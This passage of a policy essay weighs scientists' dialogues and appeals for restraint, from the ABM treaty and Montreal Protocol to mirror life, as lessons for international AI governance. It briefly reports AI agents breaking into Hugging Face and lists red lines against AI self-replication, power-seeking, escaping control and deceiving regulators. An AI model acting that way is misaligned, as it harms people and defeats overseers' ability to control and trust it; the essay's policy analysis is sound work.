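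The Soviet participants were well placed to pass on what they heard. Some had connections to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, the prime minister or members of the commission that handled arms control. Others worked under senior scientists whom these leaders respected. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them. News of the disagreement reached the political leadership, and Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group that December. One Soviet participant in Pugwash was also a KGB agent, who could have reported directly to the country's leaders.

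Dialogue with foreign colleagues did much less to change policy in the United States, where scientists mainly worked through public opinion. The army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors at 17 sites, 13 of them near major cities, and people who lived nearby were furious. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, gave them facts and arguments to use against the officials who came to reassure them, and the government cancelled the programme in March 1969. According to von Hippel, Congress began to listen to the scientists only once the public was involved, and President Nixon eventually had to trade away the American system for limits on the Soviet one.

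The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, together with an agreement on offensive weapons. The treaty banned each country from defending its whole territory against missiles. Each could protect just two places, its capital and one missile base, and in 1974 they reduced this to one. Both could continue research on missile defence. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to deploy a new missile defence system.

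### Did the scientists change the decision?

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that scientists helped persuade Soviet leaders to limit missile defence. He says that Soviet scientists had access to the leaders and used it at important moments, that Soviet officials later gave the scientists' reasons for limiting missile defence, and that none of the leaders' other motives was enough to explain the decision. Kraft and colleagues consider the book the seminal work on Pugwash.

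A later case study, based mainly on Evangelista's evidence, used the treaty to test six claims that people make for Track II dialogue:

| Claim about Track II | Support from the treaty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| It produces new policy ideas | None | The Americans already had the argument |
| It changes what participants want | Strong | The head of the Soviet delegation changed his view after meetings |
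| They would not have changed their minds otherwise | Weak | Some Soviet citizens reached the same view by reading and thinking |
| Participants change their governments' policy | Weak | They had access to leaders, but there is little record of what they told them |
| It spreads information and builds relationships | None for information, strong for relationships | Governments did not use Pugwash to exchange their plans, but scientists came to trust each other |
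| It promotes solutions that both sides can accept and that improve policy | Weak | The treaty helped relations but probably had little direct effect on the arms race |

An existing idea moved from one country to the other, and there is no evidence that the meetings produced new ones. This matters because supporters often hope that experts in a relaxed setting will find a solution that diplomats have missed. The meetings probably helped because American publications discussed missile defence in terms of American interests, whereas scientists who knew each other could explain why limits were in the Soviet interest too, answer objections, and try again at the next meeting. A Soviet scientist also had more reason to believe an American he had known for years than a Soviet leader had to believe an American official.

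That is a believable account of how the scientists changed their minds. The evidence about the leaders is much weaker. Brezhnev and his prime minister wanted an arms control success that would improve relations with Washington. If their technical advisers had also told them that effective missile defence was not feasible, they gave up almost nothing by signing the treaty and would probably have signed it without caring about the scientists' theory. If they still hoped that defences would work, the wish for better relations was probably not enough to make them sign, and the scientists' argument could have been crucial. The surviving evidence fits both explanations, which are about equally likely according to the case study.

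Even in the second story, Soviet leaders could have heard the same argument from American officials during the negotiations. If there is a 50% chance that the argument mattered and, at a guess, a 50% chance that nobody else would have got it across in time, there is a 25% chance that the scientists' dialogue was decisive. Soviet officials did use the argument, but that does not raise the chance much, because negotiators often adopt the other side's language to make agreement easier.

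Better evidence is hard to find because many documents on nuclear policy remain classified and, as Kraft and colleagues point out, informal channels are inherently difficult to assess. The Soviet system was so secretive that the lack of written appeals from scientists to leaders is only weak evidence that scientists made none. Still, without such records, Evangelista's case depends more on what scientists had the opportunity to say than on any document showing that they persuaded a leader.

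This case is also unrepresentative, because people study it as one of the most famous successes attributed to Track II. The one-in-four figure is therefore weak evidence about the next dialogue's chances. Studying the case can still help funders see how big a success can be, which is useful because a few big successes may account for most of the total benefit of the dialogues they fund. But funders also need to know how many dialogues fail for each one that succeeds, and no study of a single success can provide that number.

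The treaty's benefits are also uncertain. The Soviet stockpile kept growing fast after 1972, and neither country had been about to build a defense against a full-scale attack. The main benefit was probably political. The treaty and its companion agreement were the first arms control deal between the two countries alone, and they made later negotiations easier. This may have reduced the risk of war considerably, but nobody can measure by how much.

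### The test ban and what it left out

Gronlund also credits Pugwash with laying groundwork for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground. Public fear of fallout is a better-documented cause. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who helped found Pugwash, calculated that the American government had greatly understated the radioactivity from its tests, and newspapers reported his finding. A survey of children's teeth in St. Louis drew attention to strontium-90, a substance in fallout that takes about 30 years to lose half its radioactivity. Scientists seem to have contributed more to this treaty by informing the public than by talking to each other.

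The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least eight a year on Soviet territory, and Soviet leaders were too suspicious to allow them. American opponents of a full ban claimed that a country could hide a test by setting it off in a huge cavern, which would shrink the seismic signal by a factor of 300. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran call this claim exaggerated in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026), but it helped keep underground tests legal.

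The superpowers continued testing underground, which is why von Hippel describes the treaty as "an environmental, not an arms-control Treaty". It removed the harm that had frightened the public but did not restrain the arms race. Public alarm about AI could have a similar result if governments regulate the harms people notice most while developers keep racing.

### Scientists who built the means of checking

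In the 1980s Soviet and American scientists returned to the problem of inspection, this time with an ally in the Soviet leadership. The Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov travelled to Britain with Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1984, and was one of his close advisers after Gorbachev became leader the following March. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests, but President Reagan declined to stop American ones.

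At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that his organisation and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around both countries' nuclear test sites. Velikhov got his government's approval over the weekend and signed. By 9 July, American seismologists were in Kazakhstan with instruments chosen to record high frequencies, which make it easier to tell an explosion from an earthquake. Their Soviet colleagues went to Nevada two years later.

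Von Hippel and colleagues recall that this openness strongly impressed Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate agreed six years later. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996. It has never come into force, but the three physicists report that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998.

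Scientists also helped rescue a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The two countries had signed but not ratified it, because the Soviet side wanted to measure explosions from a distance with seismic instruments and the Americans insisted on putting a cable down a shaft next to the bomb. Cochran, Velikhov and others proposed that each country set off a nuclear explosion and let scientists from both countries measure it with both methods. The governments did this in 1988, the seismic method worked, and they ratified the treaty in 1990. Gronlund says it is no overstatement to credit a few scientists with this.

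American negotiators had refused to limit nuclear cruise missiles at sea, arguing that nobody could tell them from ordinary ones without an intrusive inspection. In 1989 Velikhov borrowed a Soviet warship for a day. With a nuclear-armed missile in one of the ship's launchers, a detector on a helicopter picked up neutrons from the warhead at distances of up to 70 metres.

These projects bear on the dispute about whether trust or inspection has to come first. The scientists set up measurements that their governments had been unable to agree on, while those governments still distrusted each other, and the results gave sceptics on both sides evidence rather than assurances. But the scientists needed permission from both governments. Gorbachev had already stopped testing and wanted the world to know it, whereas a Soviet leader with something to hide would have kept the American seismologists out.

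The clearest case of an idea from a meeting becoming policy came shortly after the Cold War arms race ended. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy that the Soviet Union could dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia did this with 500 tons of uranium from about 20,000 warheads. The sales provided about half the fuel that American nuclear power stations used in those years and earned Russia roughly $17 billion.

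This is in some ways better evidence than the missile treaty, because the idea has a known author and Neff proposed it directly to someone who could act on it. But the plan was also unusually easy to accept, because the Soviet economy was collapsing, the plan brought in money, and both governments feared that desperate workers would sell weapons material on the black market. Most of what we know about the scientists' contacts in these years comes from people who took part and are proud of what they did. Von Hippel and colleagues say only that they helped, along with many others.

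### What ordinary dialogues achieve

Few Track II dialogues include a friend of the head of government or can borrow a warship, but Founders Pledge identifies seven overlapping ways in which they might still be useful. Three work mainly through the participants, who can correct each other's misperceptions, form a community of experts whom governments later hire or consult, and stay in contact when official relations break down or a new government takes over. The other four help officials more directly. A dialogue can draw their attention to a neglected problem, work out technical details they have no time for, grow into or support official talks, and provide a back channel in a crisis.

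The Cold War record supports some of these more than others. Pugwash built a community of experts where none had existed, and the seismic stations are a good example of technical work that made officials' jobs easier. But nearly all seven depend on someone passing the ideas on to officials. Founders Pledge therefore advises donors not to fund dialogues with no connection to policymaking, and to check how ideas will reach governments on both sides.

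*Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), a review of the evidence written for the United States Institute of Peace, concentrates on conflicts between ethnic, religious and similar groups, such as Israelis and Palestinians. Most dialogues seem to change how participants think and feel about the other side, and empathy and trust usually increase. But few researchers have used randomised trials, and studies disagree about whether the changes last. Some participants return to their old views after they go home, especially if the fighting continues.

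Even less is known about what happens to an idea after the meeting. Researchers use the term "transfer" for the movement of ideas from unofficial to official talks, and most of the evidence on it comes from studies of single cases. Participants who are close to decision-makers have more influence but are less willing to think critically, so those best able to pass on new ideas may be the least likely to have them. Fisher and colleagues also report that transfer tends to go badly when ideas reach only one side. Missile defence may have been an exception because the argument came from the American side, so participants only had to pass it on to Moscow.

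For *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, Paffenholz and Hashem (2022) interviewed 31 people who took part in, organised or paid for peace efforts in the wars in Yemen and Syria. Dialogues there had mostly failed to influence official talks, chiefly because those talks had stalled. One interviewee said, "If there is no track one, it is difficult to see the end product." Another described a group of Syrian experts that met twice and sent its conclusions to the UN envoy, who passed them to the government and the opposition. The participant never heard what became of the conclusions, but suspected that the government had thrown them away.

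In a civil war, rival armies are already killing each other and the minority often suffers most, while nuclear powers in a peacetime arms race share an interest in staying alive. Dialogue on AI may therefore be easier than dialogue in Syria. Still, people who worked on these dialogues could give few detailed examples of success, which is worrying because they had good reason to remember any successes.

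Governments tend to talk when relations are already improving, which can bias even a comparison of many dialogues. Pugwash began during the thaw after Stalin's death, which Evangelista regards as a precondition for it. Suppose that relations between rivals are warming half the time. Governments permit a dialogue in 80% of warm periods and 20% of cold ones, and they reach an agreement in 50% of warm periods and 10% of cold ones, whether or not there is a dialogue. Agreements will then accompany 42% of the dialogues but only 18% of the periods without one. Dialogue will appear to more than double the chance of an agreement even though it has no effect. This spurious effect is much larger than the factor of 1.2 that Böhmelt found for unofficial talks alongside mediation.

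Selection can also make dialogue look worse than it is, because even useful dialogue will usually fail if donors send it to the most hopeless wars. Tracing what happened within a case avoids some of this bias. A general thaw could easily explain why Brezhnev wanted a treaty, but it does not easily explain why one sceptical Soviet scientist accepted a technical argument in the months after particular people explained it to him.

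### When scientists got through

In the cases where scientists had some influence, they could reach people with power, as Velikhov could reach Gorbachev, and they met often enough to get past a first refusal. The Syrian experts met only twice, so they had no chance to do that. The leaders also already had their own reasons to want something like what the scientists proposed. David Capie, in research on Southeast Asia that Fisher and colleagues discuss, likewise found that decision-makers are most likely to accept new ideas in times of change, when they are looking for them.

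These conditions come mostly from successful dialogues, so they may be less reliable than they look. Some forgotten dialogues probably met them too and achieved nothing. Still, there is a plausible reason for each. An organiser can arrange for people to meet again and can invite some whom ministers listen to, but cannot make a leader want an agreement. An organiser can also start early. The head of the Soviet delegation accepted the argument in 1964, eight years before Brezhnev signed the treaty, so if the scientists did influence the leaders, it was partly because they already had the argument ready when the leaders wanted one.

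## When have scientists' appeals restrained other technologies?

Scientists have also asked people to hold back from splicing genes, making biological weapons, releasing gases that destroy ozone, editing babies and building mirror-image organisms. Some of these appeals worked and some failed badly. The outcome seems to have depended mostly on who had to hold back, what they had to give up, and whether anyone could see them cheating.

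### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they call recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

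As far as anyone knows, everybody complied with the pause. It ended in February 1975, when about 140 people, nearly all scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of America's biomedical research, made similar precautions a condition of its grants. ORF Middle East credits the meeting with influencing both those rules and the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide.

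The pause was easy to comply with because the scientists who asked for it were among the few who could do the experiments, and they mostly knew each other. They gave up about seven months of work, and nobody was yet selling products made this way. Restraint became harder once there was more to gain. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing rivals to clone an insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material, and the public learned what had happened only months later.

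The NIH began to relax its rules at the end of the 1970s, because the feared accidents had not happened and the experiments looked much safer than they had in 1974. So Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to hold back and keep to that agreement, but it probably didn't prevent a catastrophe.

Critics, including Senator Edward Kennedy in 1975, complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months while a board of residents, most of them not scientists, studied the matter. The board let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions, which suggests that scientists had less to fear from consulting the public than many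 of them thought.

### One scientist who went ahead

By 2015 a cheap new tool called CRISPR had made it possible to edit the genes of human embryos, and any resulting children would pass the changes on to their own. In October, UN News (2015) reported that the bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, opposed any editing that would alter a patient's descendants. In December, a summit in Washington organised by American, British and Chinese scientific academies declared, without setting any penalty, that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed to it.

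In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019. He knew of the appeals, because he had been to a meeting on the ethics of gene editing and had discussed his plans with several foreign scientists. Some of them urged him not to do it, but none made his plans public. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

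Nearly every other scientist held back, but a single violation could do serious harm, and the tool was cheap enough for a great many laboratories to use. If 1,000 laboratories could edit an embryo and each had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try is 63%, compared with 1% for ten such laboratories. An appeal to a whole profession therefore has to be almost perfectly persuasive if one person who ignores it can do the damage.

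### A ban without inspectors

Biological weapons are the case in which a treaty failed most completely. President Nixon gave up America's offensive programme in 1969, after scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had argued that germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on the same scale. The United States therefore lost very little by giving them up. In 1972 the Soviet Union, the United States and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons.

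The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation. Soviet leaders soon enlarged their programme and hid much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Meselson himself found that explanation plausible for years. In the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he led the team that disproved it by showing that the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

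Scientists with access to leaders do not always urge restraint. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent Soviet biochemist, helped persuade Soviet leaders in the early 1970s that genetic engineering would produce better weapons, and his field gained money and prestige as a result. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to America, said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old facilities in 1991. If his colleagues thought the same, inspections might have removed one of the excuses for Soviet cheating as well as detecting it.

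Like the Soviet Union, South Africa broke the convention, working secretly on biological weapons in the 1980s, according to two scientists writing in Think Global Health. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss violations and expose the secrets of companies and defensive research. The convention may still have discouraged many governments from starting programmes, but it did not stop the Soviet Union's, one of the two that mattered most.

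### Why the ozone treaty worked

Companies once used gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that these gases drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Rowland campaigned for a ban, and in 1978 the United States outlawed most CFC sprays. But other uses of CFCs kept growing, which increased the danger to the ozone layer.

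In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments later agreed that rich countries would stop using them almost entirely by 1996, and gave poorer countries more time.

Only a few companies had to cut CFC production, and they had other products to sell. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had fought regulation for years. But CFCs were a small part of its business, and it could expect to profit from substitutes if its rivals had to switch too. In 1986 it backed international limits. Its customers needed chemicals for refrigeration and for cleaning circuit boards, and they didn't much care which ones they used. Governments also had their own good reasons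 to act. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits of preventing skin cancer would exceed the cost of the cuts many times over, even if no other country joined in.

Countries that cared less about skin cancer had other reasons to join. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and later they stopped importing refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from them. Suppose a country saves 3 by staying out, but loses 5 if all its trading partners are members, and proportionately less if fewer are. It does better to join once more than 60% of its trade is with members. The trade measures thus turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. To address the fear of going first, the negotiators agreed that the treaty would take effect only after at least 11 countries that together used two-thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it. China and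 India still stayed out at first, but they joined in 1991 and 1992, after the richer members had agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay for poorer countries to switch from CFCs. Every country eventually joined.

Cheating could also be detected, because CFCs mix into an atmosphere that anyone can sample. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although governments reported making almost none. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back.

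The world has now phased out about 98% of the substances that the treaty controls. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica about 25 years later. To estimate what would have happened without the treaty, NASA scientists simulated 3% annual growth in CFC use and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have gone by 2065. Some of that growth would surely have stopped anyway once people began to suffer. Even so, this is the clearest case of scientists' warnings helping to prevent a global disaster. The warning alone ended the use of CFCs in some spray cans, but the rest of the phase-out also required measured damage to the ozone layer, substitutes for CFCs and the threat of trade restrictions.

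### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things almost always use only one. Chemists can already make mirror versions of some proteins and stretches of DNA. These are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror organism would be made entirely of such molecules and could reproduce.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They thought somebody could build one within 10 to 30 years. They asked that nobody permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for it (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), but they wanted research on mirror molecules to continue.

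Some of these scientists were calling for a halt to their own work. GMWatch reports that one of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, was working towards a mirror cell until she studied the risks in detail. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that America's National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a team that wanted to build mirror cells, and that Chinese and European funders had backed related projects. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. In July 2026, Ireland also reported in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no group was known to be working on it.

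Adamala's decision is good evidence that an argument can change what a scientist does, because she had been planning to do the opposite. But the field gave up fairly little. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an opinion piece in The Straits Times by hosts of a meeting on the subject, describes hardly any benefit to making a mirror organism beyond the achievement itself. Chemists can make the useful molecules without one.

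The warning led to several meetings. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal against creating mirror life after a conference at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the first Asilomar conference. In June, about as many experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, agreed that nobody should create mirror organisms, and stressed that funders could help by refusing to fund the work. Further meetings followed in Manchester and, in September 2026, in Singapore.

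Official bodies have moved more slowly. Several American funders said in the first year that they would not pay for mirror life, while Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to define red lines.

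The firmest commitment so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, which bars federal money for creating mirror organisms. The ban is in a footnote to a policy on research that makes germs more dangerous, which President Trump had ordered in 2025 for other reasons. The scientists therefore probably didn't cause the policy, but it probably wouldn't have covered mirror organisms without their warning. A scientist who fails to report forbidden work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't forbid privately funded work, which the government says would take further legislation, and it mostly doesn't restrict research done only on computers. There is no binding international ban on creating mirror organisms.

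The hardest disagreement is over which research to restrict. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert whom Ireland interviewed, thinks a ban on work aimed directly at mirror life should be uncontroversial, and is disappointed that major scientific bodies haven't imposed one. He would also rather nobody built a mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery cells use to make proteins, because it would be a big step towards a mirror cell. Others want a mirror ribosome because it would make drugs easier to manufacture. Biologists who work on ordinary synthetic cells are also solving some of the other problems involved in building a mirror cell. In 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from non-living chemicals, and it grew and divided for a few generations.

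Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that attempts to create mirror life would be hard to spot because there are few reliable early signs, and that some scientists may go ahead because they reject the warning or think they can control the result. They advise the United States to promise never to build a mirror organism, even if it suspects that others are doing so, and to work with China first. If the warning is right, this advice makes sense, because a second mirror organism would add to the danger without protecting anyone from the first. A country that believes the scientists therefore has no reason to race, whereas AI developers who believe warnings about AI may still want to win.

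### What treaties usually achieve

These cases are famous, so they may be a poor guide to what an ordinary agreement achieves. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to find every study that had measured a treaty's effects. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that his team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 such studies. The team pooled the 82 better ones and found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects.

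A review of treaties found that enforcement was the only feature under negotiators' control that seemed able to make treaties in fields such as the environment and human rights more effective. This supports the view that appeals without penalties achieve little. But the review also found that effective treaties worked more through socialisation and shared norms than through slow legal processes, which is closer to what supporters of dialogue would expect.

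One serious limit of a pooled result like this is that it combines very different outcomes. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a plan for a similar review, lists economic growth, health and trade flows among the outcomes to compare. An average across these is weak evidence of whether an agreement on AI would hold.

The effects of the most successful treaties can also be the hardest to measure. Suppose a treaty's members each cut their pollution from 100 units to 40, and other countries each cut theirs from 100 to 50 because they buy the members' cleaner machines. A researcher who compares the two groups will credit the treaty with a cut of 10 units per country, when it saved 60 in each member country and 50 in each of the others. If every country joins, as with the Montreal Protocol, there are no outsiders to compare.

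The finding on enforcement could also partly reflect which treaties include penalties. Governments accept penalties most readily when they already intend to comply, so treaties with penalties would do better even if the penalties had no effect. I am less doubtful of the finding because the cases fit it. The ozone treaty had trade penalties, and the germ weapons treaty had none that worked.

### Which of these cases is AI most like?

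| Technology | Who had to hold back | Cost of holding back | Could others see cheating? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small group of biologists | A few months' delay | Partly, through colleagues and funders | They paused, then worked under rules |
| Edited embryos | Any laboratory with the skills | Fame for the first to do it | Not until the births | One scientist went ahead |
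| Biological weapons | Governments | Small for the US, large in Soviet eyes | Hardly at all | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| CFCs | A few chemical companies and their customers | Modest once substitutes existed | Yes, in the air | A phase-out of about 98% |
| Mirror life | A few research groups | Small so far | Hardly at all | Known projects stopped, with no global ban |

The most hopeful similarity between AI and CFCs is that few companies made CFCs and only a few can train the most capable AI models, so an agreement would not need the consent of thousands of laboratories. That advantage will shrink if training becomes cheaper or if developers publish the weights of dangerous models. AI would then be more like embryo editing, which many laboratories can do.

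The private gains from continuing to develop AI are much larger than they were for mirror life or for the recombinant DNA experiments that biologists paused in 1974. DuPont could give up CFCs and sell its customers another refrigerant. But a frontier AI developer sells capability, so a less capable model is a poor substitute unless customers also value safety and can tell which models are safe.

The thresholds are uncertain too, as they are with the mirror ribosome, and groups in the laboratory games did badly when they didn't know where disaster began. Every tonne of CFCs did some harm, so the ozone negotiators could choose a percentage cut and tighten it later without finding an exact threshold.

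Violations of an AI agreement would probably be easier to detect than a germ weapons programme but harder to detect than CFCs. A large data centre is difficult to hide, but it looks much the same from the outside whether it is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. The difficulty of detecting violations also limits how far governments can copy the trade measures that worked for ozone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes a market ban on unsafe AI, which would use the same kind of pressure, but nobody yet has a test for whether an AI model is safe that is as simple as a customs officer's test for CFCs in a refrigerator.

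## Does discussion bring AI experts closer to agreement?

Politicians are unlikely to agree on how dangerous AI is while the experts who advise them disagree. Since 2023, scientists from China and the West have signed a series of joint statements on AI, which suggests that discussion can bring experts together. But in two studies, worried and sceptical people argued about AI for weeks or months, and hardly anybody changed their mind.

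### Five meetings of Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial, or Track II, meetings for scientists and governance experts. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. All four are computer scientists. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the first meeting's statement, whose 19 signatories agreed that AI may threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. Four more meetings have followed.

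| Meeting | Main worry | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse, and systems that escape human control | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Systems that cross five red lines | Access to world markets only for countries whose rules meet global standards |
| Venice, September 2024 | Governments unprepared for sudden danger | Emergency plans, proof of safety before release, research on verification |
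| Shanghai, July 2025 | Systems that deceive their makers | Mandatory safety tests, red lines that others can verify, designs that are safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Terrorists and criminals who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons | Tests before release, restricted access, screening of DNA orders |

The Beijing participants set out their red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wanted no AI system to:

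- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

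People with very different views can accept words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", because each person can decide later what the words mean. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, nobody could tell from the fourth line whether the damage was bad enough to cross it.

The Venice participants recognised the problem and, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), called for more scientific agreement on risks and red lines. They also called for early-warning thresholds to show when a model was approaching a red line. A developer whose model passed a threshold would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists its design was safe. Al-Sibai, in *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, found the statement much clearer about what to do than about what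 might go wrong.

Even the requests may have been hard to agree on. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by Gardels, includes a version of the Venice text with a request for safety research funds equal to a third of AI research and development spending. In an archived copy, the request is only for "a significant fraction". Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting, so he may have had an earlier draft. If so, somebody probably objected to the number.

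In London the group discussed AI-driven attacks, a danger that rival governments can more easily oppose together. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports their warning that groups with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), gives the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. The signatories also called for a legal compact on testing and delayed release because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough.

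### Did governments use the statements?

In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers' announcement of the Venice statement, Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the group's statements as a reference when writing policies and regulations, but he gave no examples there. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, also credits the Oxford and Beijing statements with informing official negotiations. But the source cited nearest to this claim is a paper led by a researcher at the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, so the report is hardly independent confirmation.

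In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee warned in its *AI Safety Governance Framework* that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. These warnings resemble the red lines that scientists had presented to senior Chinese officials in Beijing six months earlier. The timing fits Zhang's claim, but researchers had been writing about these dangers for more than a decade. Chinese officials could also have heard about them from Yao or Zhang without any foreigners present.

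Similar wording can also be misleading. The Venice participants called AI safety a global public good. The Chinese government called AI itself an "international public good" in its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by the Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf. Calling safety a public good is a reason to share the work of preventing accidents, while calling AI one is a reason to spread the technology.

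In July 2026, President Xi Jinping mentioned the loss of control over AI in a public speech. Analysts in DigiChina's *Forum* know of no earlier time he had done so, but they doubt that China's leaders necessarily mean the same thing by loss of control as safety researchers do. An essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's main theory journal used a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's own judgement and power.

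A better test is whether anyone adopted an idea that few other people were proposing. Registration of powerful models doesn't qualify, because President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs the day before the Oxford statement came out. The demand that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety is more distinctive, but no major government or frontier developer appears to have adopted it. The statements may have helped Chinese officials to take loss of control seriously, but the public evidence for this is much weaker than it is for the Soviet scientist who changed his mind about missile defence.

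### Reports that a hundred experts can accept

At the first AI summit, in 2023, governments asked for a shared assessment of the science. This became the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and more than 30 people write. It is separate from the scientific panel that the United Nations later created. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and then senior scientists, companies, campaigners and advisers nominated by governments comment on a combined draft. The writers consider the comments but have the final say.

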